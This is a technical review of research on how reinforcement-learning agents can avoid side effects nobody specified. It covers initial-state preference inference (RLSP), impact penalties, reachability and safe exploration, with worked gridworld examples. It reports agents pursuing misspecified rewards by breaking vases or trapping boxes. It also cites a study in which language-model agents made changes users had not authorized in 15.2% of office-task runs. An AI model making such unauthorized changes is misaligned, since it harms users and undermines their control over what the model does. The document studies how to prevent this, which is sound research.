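# How reinforcement learning agents can detect side effects nobody specified: initial-state inference, reachability, attainable utility and future tasks

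## The side effects problem and how it is stated formally

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, which usually covers the task and leaves out nearly everything else in the agent's environment. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task does not require. The side effects problem is how to get agents to avoid such changes when nobody has listed them in advance.

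*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual example of a side effect. Alice sends a household robot to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its path. The robot earns the same reward for reaching the door whether or not the vase breaks, so it takes the shorter route, through the vase. This behavior is optimal under the specified reward, which is the function Alice wrote down, but it does badly under the true reward, which would express everything she wants and which nobody wrote down.

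Forbidding the robot from doing anything it can't undo would rule out too much. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase example with one in which an agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the first agent can reach its destination without breaking anything if it takes a little longer, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A hard constraint against irreversible acts would block the omelette however large the reward for making one. A useful method has to stop the first agent from breaking the vase and let the second break the eggs, without anyone telling it about vases or eggs.

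Under this definition, a side effect is any change the task doesn't require, even if the change is harmless or welcome. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* uses a broader definition that covers any unintended consequence of an agent's action. It gives the example of a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors. If the robot can't avoid the ants, running over them is not a side effect under the narrower definition, because the task requires it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) concede that there is no need to avoid a side effect everybody likes. But they expect side effects to be bad on average, because the world may already reflect people's preferences before the agent arrives, and an arbitrary change tends to move it away from them.

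### Why a list of forbidden effects fails

If Alice thinks of the vase beforehand, she can give the robot negative reward for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be many different kinds of "vase": the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. By rewarding only one aspect of a large environment, a designer implicitly expresses indifference to the others, and an agent that optimizes that reward may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. The designer should have specified something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has a formula for those constraints.

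In practice designers watch the agent, notice what goes wrong and amend the reward. That is tedious, and it catches only the side effects somebody foresaw or observed, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. It can also come too late. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat specification as a game in rounds, where the designers supply a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it. If a factory robot wrecks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting the reward does not bring the equipment back. (For an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, a hand-made list can be good enough. The complaint is that it scales badly.)

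The difficulty is related to the older frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes posed in 1969 for programs that reason in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one giving an object's colour after it is painted and the other its position after it is moved. If somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Somebody has to add rules stating that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, almost M × N such rules are needed.

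Specifying a reward raises the same challenge, since the designer has to consider everything in the environment that the agent should leave alone. Logicians have more or less solved the technical frame problem by formalizing a default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. That solution doesn't carry over directly, because it is a rule for predicting what will stay the same. Alice's robot may correctly predict that the vase will break, but its reward doesn't depend on that prediction. A counterpart for rewards would be a default against changing things, with exceptions for whatever the task needs. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to think such a general default is feasible. Side effects may have more in common across tasks than the tasks themselves do, since knocking over furniture, for example, is probably bad whether the robot's job is painting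 or cleaning.

### The vase room as a decision process

Researchers in this field describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A state s fully describes the room at one moment by giving the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. An action a is one of the robot's moves. The transition function p(s′|s,a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Stepping onto the vase's square leads with probability 1 to a state with a broken vase, and no action leads from there to a state with a whole one.

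The reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each state and action, such as 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward received after t steps by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and learning means searching for the policy that collects the most discounted reward.

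The methods that follow use two further quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted reward obtainable from state s. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. If γ is 0.9 and the first step is not discounted, the four-step route through the vase is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the six-step route around it is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. The value of the starting state is therefore 0.729, from the route that breaks the vase. Because Alice left the vase out of the reward, V is the same on any given square whether the vase is whole or broken.

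Most of the methods also need a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. In the vase room, Q(start, no-op) is 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656, since the robot loses one step and then proceeds as before. Trains run and food gets eaten whether or not a robot is present, and comparing an action with the no-op is one way to separate the robot's effects from everything else that happens.

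### Adding what is missing, or charging for change

One general strategy is to infer the missing part of the reward and add it. Shah and colleagues write a reward as θ·f(s), a sum of state features f(s) weighted by θ. In their vase room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether the robot stands on a carpet, and which door it has reached. The specified reward θ_spec puts weight only on the purple door. Their algorithm infers a second set of weights, θ_Alice, from the state of the room when the robot arrives, when the vase is still whole although Alice has been walking about. The robot then optimizes θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where λ sets how much the specified reward counts. If the inference goes well, the sum includes the negative weight on broken vases that Alice forgot to specify.

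The other strategy makes no attempt to learn what Alice likes. It subtracts a charge for change from the specified reward. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues gave it in 2018, the agent receives at each step

r(s,a) − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where the current state is the one the action has just produced. The baseline state is the state with which the agent's current state is compared, for instance the one that would hold had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d is the formula that says how far the current state is from the baseline state. The number β is the penalty weight, and trades the charge against the task.

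The same formula can stop the robot from breaking the vase and still let the cook break eggs. Let d be 1 whenever something that is whole in the baseline state is broken, and 0 otherwise. If the robot breaks the vase on the second of its four steps, it incurs a penalty of β on the second, third and fourth, for a discounted total of (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)β ≈ 2.44β. Going around the vase reduces its discounted reward by only 0.729 − 0.590 ≈ 0.139, so the robot goes around for any β above about 0.057. Suppose the cook likewise breaks the eggs on the second step and receives a reward of 1 on the fourth. The cook's only alternative is to make no omelette and receive 0, so cooking is worthwhile if 2.44β is less than 0.729, or β is below about 0.30. Between those two values, the agent avoids breaking the vase but breaks the eggs, even though d is 1 after either breakage, because it would give up much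 more task reward by not cooking than by going around the vase. Finding such a β in a real problem is harder.

That d was chosen to single out breakage. A general deviation measure has to work without such hints, and simple distances between states depend heavily on how the states are described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant part of the room under one description and constantly changing under another. Philosophers met the same obstacle in the frame problem. Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so flicking one switch changes a property of every particle in the universe. Whether an action changes a lot or a little depends on which properties are counted. Most later measures are based on what the agent can still do from the state it has reached, rather than on how many properties changed.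 The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues adds a reward for keeping future tasks achievable instead of a penalty.

A penalty on change applies to every change, including those that people would welcome. This is the main objection that Shah and colleagues raise against penalties. Initial-state inference can in principle tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones, but unlike a penalty, it requires assumptions about how Alice behaved before the robot came.

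### Harm done while learning

Safe exploration is a related problem that can also involve broken vases. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of them do lasting damage. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This kind of harm can occur even when the reward function is correct, because it comes from the agent's ignorance, and it stops if the agent survives long enough to learn.

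Side effects come from a flaw in the reward, so further learning doesn't help. Alice's robot breaks the vase *because* it has learned the best policy for that reward. Turner and colleagues distinguish this problem from safe learning, whose methods aim to prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training but can still settle on an arbitrarily undesirable policy if the objective is misspecified. Still, several safe exploration methods require the agent to remain able to return to its starting state, and the reachability penalties grew out of that idea.

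### Why the experiments use gridworlds

Most of the evidence comes from gridworlds, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes as two-dimensional grids of cells. The agent occupies one cell and moves to adjacent ones. Gridworlds are easy to learn and have few confounding factors, so researchers can usually see why an agent misbehaves. Each environment in the paper also has a second score, called the performance function, which the agent never observes. This function captures what the designer wants and stands in for the true reward.

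Their side effects environment puts a box between the agent and its goal. The agent loses 1 point per time step and gains 50 at the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for that. A slightly longer path pushes the box sideways, where the agent can still move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this level, reports that the short path earns 45 points on the visible score and 35 on the hidden one, while the longer path earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the visible score therefore gains 2 points by pushing the box into the corner.

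Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million time steps each. After training, both agents collected high visible reward in the box level but disregarded whether anyone could move the box back. On a separate island level, built to test safe exploration, both learned a good policy for reaching the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. These results did not surprise the researchers, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for handling such problems.

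A gridworld works best as a minimal check. A method that fails on a board of at most ten by ten cells is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated environment, but it may pass only because the board is so small. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite can reveal problems but cannot prove there are none. Evaluations on larger tasks now exist for agents built on language models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 such models on 201 office tasks and checked each run for changes the user had not authorized. This standard differs somewhat from checking for changes the task did not require. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

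## Inferring what people want from the state they left behind

Shah and colleagues found that the state of a room contains information about what people like, which a penalty on change does not. Alice has been living in the room, and before the robot arrives she has had many chances to alter the things she cares about. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, apply this to an unbroken vase. Alice would probably have broken it at some point if she didn't care whether it broke, and certainly if she wanted it broken. She therefore most likely took care to keep it whole, and the robot should do the same.

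*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example in which a robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. The robot never watched people walk around the carpet, but they must have been doing so because it is pristine. The robot can reasonably infer that it should stay off the carpet too.

A detail of the room reveals more about what Alice wants if it took effort. An intact vase in a busy spot suggests that she wants it whole, because she has to pay attention to avoid breaking it. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so the robot would find it dusty under most of her possible preferences, and the dust is no evidence that she likes dust.

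The same idea explains why doing nothing is often, though not always, a reasonable default. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that minimizes its effects, so it fetches Alice's coffee from a shop because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker. A robot that knew what Alice wanted could make the coffee.

### Alice as a noisily rational planner

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) is an algorithm that turns this idea into a calculation. It starts from one guess at Alice's reward function and improves it step by step. There are far too many possible reward functions for the robot to simulate how Alice would have behaved under each and keep those that lead to the room it found. To improve its guess, RLSP needs a formula for how likely Alice is to behave in a particular way, given her reward function.

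The reward function is the weighted sum of state features from the previous section, θ·f(s), so the unknown is the list of weights θ.

The model of Alice comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from somebody's behavior. Usually many reward functions explain the same behavior, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) notes. The paper applies a remedy that is still standard, based on the principle of maximum entropy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the principle as a rule for choosing, among the probability distributions that fit the data, the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least beyond the data.

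Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adapted the rule to situations in which information arrives bit by bit. Causal entropy adds up the randomness in each of a person's choices, given the state she is in when she makes it. Alice can respond to what has already happened but not to how things will later turn out. The resulting model gives the probability that she takes action a in state s at time t:

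π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)), where V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a))

Here Q_t(s,a) is the total she can expect from taking action a and then carrying on with the same noisy rule. It adds up her rewards, without discounting, and the entropy of her later choices, because the model assumes that she maximizes randomness as well as reward. The term V_t(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Alice has two actions to choose from. If their Q-values are equal, she picks each half the time. If one is higher by 1 she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 5, about 99.3% of the time. She makes mistakes mainly when they cost her little. (The size of the weights therefore means something. Multiplying all of them by ten would describe an Alice with the same priorities who makes far fewer mistakes.)

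### The probability of the room as the robot found it

Inverse reinforcement learning normally starts from demonstrations, where the learner watches every step. The robot has only a single state, s_0, which is the room on its arrival. Alice started T steps earlier in a state s_{−T} and has been acting ever since. Shah and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in s_0:

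p(s_0|θ) = Σ p(s_{−T}, a_{−T}, …, s_{−1}, a_{−1}, s_0 | θ)

The probability of one past is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action Alice took and of each state that followed. RLSP searches for the θ that maximizes the total probability of all pasts that end in the observed state.

An invented example shows how much a single state can reveal. Suppose Alice passes the vase n times before the robot arrives, each time going either round it or through it, and both routes are equally long. If the vase is in pieces at the end, her reward falls by w, and nothing else affects her reward. Only Alice's choices are uncertain, so the environment is deterministic. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that in deterministic environments the model reduces to an earlier one, in which the probability of a whole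 trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward.

There are 2^n possible paths. Only one of them, going round every time, leaves the vase whole. Its total reward is 0, so it counts for e^0 = 1. Each of the other 2^n − 1 paths counts for e^(−w). The probability that the robot finds an intact vase is therefore

P(intact) = 1/(1 + (2^n − 1)e^(−w))

If Alice passes the vase once, it stays intact with probability 0.5 if she doesn't care about it (w = 0) and 0.993 if she does (w = 5), so finding it intact favors w = 5 by about 2 to 1. If she passes it ten times, the probabilities are 1/1024 and 0.127, and an intact vase favors w = 5 by about 130 to 1. If she never passes it, the vase is intact for any w, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

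A probability of 0.127 that the vase survives all ten passes seems low for somebody who cares about it. It is low because the model also rewards randomness in Alice's later choices. If she breaks the vase on the first pass, she can pick either route at random on the other nine, whereas keeping it whole means going round it every time. She therefore goes round it with a probability of only 0.56 on the first pass, compared with 0.993 on the last pass if it is still whole. Few real people plan like this, but the vase is still more likely to survive with w = 5 than with w = 0.

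### How the algorithm improves its guess

RLSP finds the best θ by gradient ascent. It repeatedly works out which small change to θ would raise p(s_0|θ) fastest, and makes that change. The direction is

∇ ln p(s_0|θ) = Σ p(past|s_0, θ) · ∇ ln p(past, s_0|θ)

where the sum runs over all possible pasts. The second factor is the change to θ that would make one particular past more likely, and it is what ordinary maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning would compute if the robot had watched that past happen. The first factor is the probability of that past given the room and the current guess. In effect, RLSP treats every simulated past as a demonstration and gives more weight to the plausible ones.

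In a deterministic environment, the gradient for one past is the feature total Alice accumulated along it minus the total expected under the model from the same starting point. In the illustration, every past that fits the evidence ends with no broken vases. With ten passes and a current guess of w = 0, the expected number of broken vases under the model is 0.999. The difference is −0.999, so RLSP makes the weight on broken vases more negative. At w = 5 the expected number is still 0.87, so RLSP keeps moving the weight in the same direction.

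Random environments need a further term that corrects for luck, because Alice did not know which outcome would follow when she chose an action. Ziebart and colleagues used a gradient that relies on luck averaging out over many demonstrations. Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient because a single state provides nothing to average over.

Going through the pasts one by one would be hopeless. With five actions available at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. RLSP avoids this with dynamic programming, which reuses the results for each state instead of recomputing them for every path:

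1. It works backwards from time 0 to find Alice's policy and her expected future features in every state at every time.
2. It works forwards from s_{−T}. For every state it keeps two running totals, the probability that Alice has got there and the gradient contributions of all the paths that lead there.
3. At time 0 it takes the two totals for s_0 and divides the gradient total by the probability.
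4. It adjusts θ and starts again.

This is manageable in a gridworld, where a computer can list every state.

In the illustration, a larger w always makes an intact vase more probable, so the gradient never reaches zero and, without some restraint, the best estimate of w would be infinite. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior, a probability distribution over θ that the algorithm starts with before it uses any evidence from the room. They use a Gaussian, or bell curve, which makes very large weights improbable. If the curve is centered at zero with a standard deviation of 3, the best estimate of w in the illustration is about 1.6 after one pass and 6.2 after ten. They also tried sampling from the whole range of plausible weights. Sampling would show which features the robot is unsure about, but it was slower and noisier in initial experiments, and they did not test it further.

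The inferred weights, θ_Alice, are not much use as instructions. RLSP infers them by assuming that Alice was steering toward s_0, so s_0 is very likely to be the best possible state under those weights. A robot that starts there and optimizes θ_Alice alone will probably stand still. To make it do useful work, Shah and colleagues have it optimize the sum θ_Alice + λθ_spec.

### What happened in the gridworlds

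Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot optimized the specified reward alone. A second also paid a penalty for any difference between the current features and those of s_0. A third used relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be had it done nothing. They tuned the trade-off λ for every method. These are the results when the robot knows Alice's starting state:

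| Method | Vase room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries (easy) | Batteries (hard) | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Penalty on feature changes | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds if the penalty is small | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds if the penalty is small | fails | succeeds |
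| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the vase room, RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot goes around the vase. It also infers a small positive weight on standing on carpets, only because Alice's likely routes to her door cross them. The two penalty methods also protect the vase, so this room does not distinguish between the methods.

The second room adds a toy train that moves along a fixed track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the feature penalty breaks the train immediately, because that stops the train's location from changing. Relative reachability avoids this, since breaking the train is irreversible. RLSP also leaves the train alone, because it infers a negative weight on broken trains. It infers no weight on any particular location, since the train's location does not help to explain the state of the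 room.

The apple room has three apple trees and a basket. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. Apples don't get into baskets by themselves, so RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in baskets, and the robot starts picking. RLSP also infers a negative weight on apples on trees and a small positive weight on carrying apples. Neither is part of the task, but the robot still harvests correctly.

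The penalties could not succeed in this room because the specified reward is zero everywhere and a penalty can only subtract from it. A penalized robot can therefore do no better than stay idle. The test shows that RLSP can infer a task nobody specified, which is a different ability from avoiding side effects.

The battery room tests whether a method can recognize a welcome effect. The train, now unbreakable, stops after ten time steps unless somebody puts in a fresh battery, and the supply of batteries is never restocked. Alice started with two and one is left. She wants the train to keep running and the robot to be at the purple door. The specified reward covers both wishes in the easy version but only the door in the hard version.

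Both penalties apply when the robot uses up the battery. In the easy version, the reward for a running train can outweigh a small penalty, but the hard version has no such reward, so the robot lets the train stop. RLSP starts from the fact that a battery is gone and the train is still running. The most likely explanation is that Alice used the battery to keep the train going, so the robot infers that she wants it to run and delivers the last battery.

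However, RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes batteries. A single state barely distinguishes wanting the train to run from wanting to be rid of batteries. Both lead to the same behavior in this room, but a robot with these weights might throw away batteries that Alice was saving in another room.

Shah and colleagues are not sure that learning tasks this way is desirable, since the robot may perform the inferred task instead of the one Alice sets. In the vase and train rooms, RLSP is no better than relative reachability at avoiding side effects in the narrow sense.

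### Why the robot breaks the far-away vase

In the last room, RLSP does worse than both penalties. The vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly on the robot's route. Alice would hardly ever have broken it, whatever she thought of vases. This is the case n = 0 in the illustration, where an intact vase is no evidence about her preferences. RLSP infers a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase. The penalties protect it because they do not depend on where Alice has been.

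The robot does better when it doesn't know where Alice started. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior over her starting state, meaning that every state was equally likely. RLSP then also accounts for pasts in which Alice began at the purple door. Her shortest route from there to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is evidence that she avoided it, and the robot avoids it too.

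In the illustration, suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice passed the vase once or never. The probability of an intact vase is then 0.75 if w = 0 and 0.997 if w = 5, which favors w = 5 by 1.33 to 1. This evidence is stronger than for a vase she certainly never passed (1 to 1) and weaker than for one she certainly passed once (2 to 1). Both differences appeared in the experiments, where the uniform prior led the robot to protect the far-away vase but reduced the penalty on broken vases in the ordinary vase room.

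In the other rooms, the uniform prior changed the reward weights, but the robot still behaved well. In the vase room, RLSP no longer gave carpets a spurious positive weight, because it didn't rely on the few routes that fit one known starting point. In the apple room, the weight on apples in baskets fell, since the basket might already have held one or two when Alice began. In both versions of the battery room, the robot still delivered the battery.

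In the far-away vase room, Alice did start in the bottom left corner, so this repair works only because the robot allows for journeys she did not make. More accurate information about Alice would lead it to break the vase. The repair would also fail to protect a vase that no plausible route passes, from any starting point.

### If the robot misjudges how long Alice has been there

RLSP also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed value while keeping the true one fixed. They used the uniform prior for this test because with a known starting state, the algorithm often detects that no past of the assumed length could have led to s_0.

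If the assumed T is too small, RLSP performs worse because one or two actions could have served many different goals, which leaves it uncertain about Alice's reward. If T is too large, RLSP still infers correctly what the robot should not do. A vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence that somebody was careful, just as ten passes are stronger evidence than one in the illustration. Overestimating T therefore exaggerates how much Alice cares about the vase, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary.

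Overestimating how long Alice acted does more harm to inferred tasks. If the agent assumes she picked two apples in 100 steps, it concludes that she can't have cared much about apples, because she had time to pick many more. The same assumption is worse in the battery room, where it implies that she must have waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which fits no reward function well.

In these experiments, the robot at worst did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues caution that this robustness may be specific to their gridworlds. People in the real world make long plans, and RLSP could infer bad rewards if the assumed T is too short to cover a whole plan. The researchers do not know whether this will be a problem in practice.

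### Does RLSP interfere with events the robot did not cause?

In the 2019 version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues expect RLSP to cause interference in changing environments because it uses the starting state as its baseline. They use "interference" to mean that the robot stops events it did not cause, such as a person eating food.

The toy train example partly addresses this. The feature penalty compares the current state with s_0, and its robot breaks the train. RLSP's reward makes no such comparison. Instead, RLSP uses s_0 as evidence about Alice, together with a model of how the world works. That model includes the train moving by itself, so RLSP does not conclude that Alice wants the train to stay where it is.

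But the train is an easy case, because nothing irreversible happens to it unless the robot steps on it. Krakovna and colleagues are concerned about irreversible events, which they test with a sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. On its way to the goal, the robot can take the dish off the belt, but it should not.

RLSP's behavior there would depend on the past it simulates. If the dish hasn't reached the customer yet, it would be uneaten whatever Alice wanted, and RLSP would learn nothing from it. If Alice had had many chances to let somebody eat the dish and it was still uneaten, RLSP would infer that she likes uneaten sushi. The robot would then have a reason to stop the customer from eating it.

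RLSP inferred this kind of reward in the apple room. It put a positive weight on apples in baskets, so the robot loses reward whenever somebody takes one out to eat and would gain by preventing that. Nobody in the room takes apples out to eat, so the experiment doesn't test whether the robot would interfere.

RLSP goes wrong partly because it models Alice as if her plans ended when the robot arrives, and so treats the state at that moment as something she wanted for its own sake. Shah gives the example of a robot that arrives the day before she moves house and concludes that she likes having moving boxes in her living space. He considers the assumption a mistake carried over from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where it is more reasonable because the learner watches a complete demonstration. He and his colleagues noticed the mistake when the work was nearly done and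 did not redo the work.

Shah did not try RLSP on the test environments of Krakovna and colleagues. RLSP's central assumption is that someone has been arranging the environment to suit their preferences. Nobody has done so in those environments, so he expects that RLSP would very likely fail there. That is a fair reason not to run the tests, but it does not answer the objection. The toy train shows that RLSP does not resist every change, but there is no comparable evidence that it would allow irreversible events that other people want to happen.

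### What the robot has to know beforehand

RLSP can infer so much from one state because the robot already knows the dynamics, meaning how the world changes by itself and in response to actions. Without that knowledge, it could not tell whether people caused a feature of the room or it came about by itself. For example, a robot that didn't know that dust settles would conclude that Alice had made an effort to get her vase dusty. Such a robot can't learn the dynamics from the one state it has observed, so it would have to build a model while acting in the room and revise its estimate of what Alice wants as the model improved.

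Shah is not too worried about this requirement. Dynamics are facts about the world and do not depend on anybody's values, so he expects powerful AI systems to understand them well. He says a robot that didn't know the dynamics could still look for regularities. After noticing many intact vases, it might keep vases intact, but it might equally make sure that nobody puts up warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs have none.

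A harder problem is that the method relies on hand-chosen features, and Krakovna and colleagues object that this keeps it from being general in its present form. RLSP inferred that broken vases are bad, and roughly how bad, but it could not have learned a weight for them if Shah and colleagues had left the number of broken vases out of f(s). The designer no longer has to decide which changes are bad, but still has to think of the things that might matter, which is a milder form of the difficulty with lists of forbidden effects.

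Dropping the features and allowing any reward function would not help either. The inference would typically settle on a degenerate one, which gives a reward of 1 to s_0 and 0 to every other state. That reward function explains the evidence perfectly, and a robot optimizing it would leave everything as it is. Shah is unsure whether good features are more like empirical facts, which a capable system would discover anyway, or more like values. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both the hand-coded features and the known dynamics with learned ones.

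### Preferences nobody acted on

Even with perfect dynamics and features, RLSP can find only those preferences that Alice's actions helped to satisfy. People want oxygen in the air, but Shah and colleagues point out that it is there in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer that anyone cares about it. Worse, a robot that assumes people bring about what they want could conclude that they want more carbon dioxide in the air, because human activity has been adding it.

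The far-away vase is a small version of the same problem. In both cases, something people value is in good condition for reasons unrelated to their actions, so its condition is no evidence that they value it. Shah and colleagues think the atmosphere has limited relevance for household robots, but that such cases may matter for more capable systems. Those systems could affect many more things that people have never had to protect.

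The algorithm also assumes one person with fixed preferences. Most rooms reflect a compromise between people who want different things, and preferences change over time. If one person likes the window open and another likes it shut, whether the robot finds it open may depend on who left last.

### When the inferred and specified rewards conflict

Alice gives the robot a task because she wants something to change. The inferred reward, θ_Alice, usually favors keeping things as they are, so it tends to conflict with the reward for the task. For example, θ_Alice doesn't reward tidying a messy room, even if Alice has just told the robot to tidy it.

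When the two rewards are added, a single weight, λ, determines how every conflict between them is settled. Shah and colleagues also tried centering the Gaussian prior for θ_Alice on θ_spec instead of on zero, and using the result directly as the final reward. This prior assumes that Alice's reward probably resembles the one she wrote for the robot, but the two predictably differ because she wrote the robot's reward to change a room she had already arranged. The two methods performed very similarly in the experiments, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust.

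In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied the conflict between two sources of reward information. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. An agent can confidently infer one preference from her words and another from her behavior, but at least one inference must be wrong. The textbook approach multiplies the probabilities that the two sources give to each possible reward function. If the sources conflict, every reward function gets a very low probability from one of them, and rescaling the tiny products is likely to give a meaningless result.

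They would rather have the agent become less certain, so that it keeps its options open and asks. Simply adding the two rewards doesn't allow this, because it yields a single reward function with no uncertainty. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates a mixture of behavior from two agents, one optimizing the first reward and the other optimizing the second. It then uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of candidate reward functions.

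Krasheninnikov and his co-authors prove that an agent following any of these candidates can expect at least as much true reward as it would get by following the worse of the two original rewards. This is reassuring if one of the originals is good and the other harmless, but if following one of them would lead the agent to break vases, the guarantee still allows that.

The researchers tested the method in a small cooking gridworld. In one test, the kitchen contained a cake, from which RLSP inferred a weight of about 0.1 on cakes and almost nothing on other dishes. The specified reward also favored cake, and the robot baked another one under six of the seven methods for combining rewards, including the plain sum. In the tests where one reward favored cake and the other toast, the researchers specified both rewards rather than inferring one with RLSP. One reward was least likely to override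 the other under the new method and a variant of it, although the robot occasionally did nothing when it should have made dough, which both dishes need.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed, as future work, splitting θ_Alice into two parts. One would describe Alice's task, such as going to the black door, and the other would describe the things she wants left as they are, such as vases. The robot would add only the second part to its specified reward, which would also keep it from picking apples unasked. To tell the two parts apart, the algorithm could compare people who pursue different tasks but share background preferences. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about a conflict and ask her what she wants.

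### Shah's view of impact penalties

Although the experiments compare RLSP with penalties, Shah wrote in an online discussion that he doesn't see it as a drop-in replacement for them. He would like a penalty to prevent catastrophes, leave the agent able to do what people want, and assume nothing about what people value. He doubts that relative reachability or attainable utility, the two best-known penalties, can do all of this at any setting. If the penalty is too small, it won't prevent catastrophes, and if it is too large, it will block useful work. At intermediate settings, he thinks it would fail to prevent some catastrophes and also block some useful work.

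RLSP gives up neutrality about values so that the robot can take irreversible actions that people want. It is not meant to prevent catastrophes, and Shah does not propose using the inferred preferences as an agent's complete objective. Without a good model of human mistakes, an agent that learns from what people did cannot do better than they did, and it would mostly leave things as they are.

A commenter asked how RLSP would compare with recording many people's behavior for months and applying inverse reinforcement learning to the data. Shah guessed that the recordings would work better, because they contain far more data and because slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions cause large errors in what RLSP infers, but he added that both would be bad. He does claim that the state of the world contains information about what people want, especially about what a robot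 should not do, and that an algorithm can in principle extract it.

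## Penalizing lost reachability

RLSP does not protect the far-away vase because the room contains no evidence that Alice cares about it. Reachability penalties don't need such evidence, because they depend on which states the agent can still reach. Once the vase breaks, the agent can no longer reach any state in which it is whole.

### Keeping a way back to the start

The idea comes from research on safe exploration. Many exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems aren't ergodic. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly, for example, can't recover on its own. They therefore restrict the agent to δ-safe policies, which require that an agent recalled at a random moment be able to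 return to its home state with probability at least δ.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in general. Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently but that sometimes rules out safe routes. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that can descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.98, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, and with δ at 0.70, about eleven times as much.

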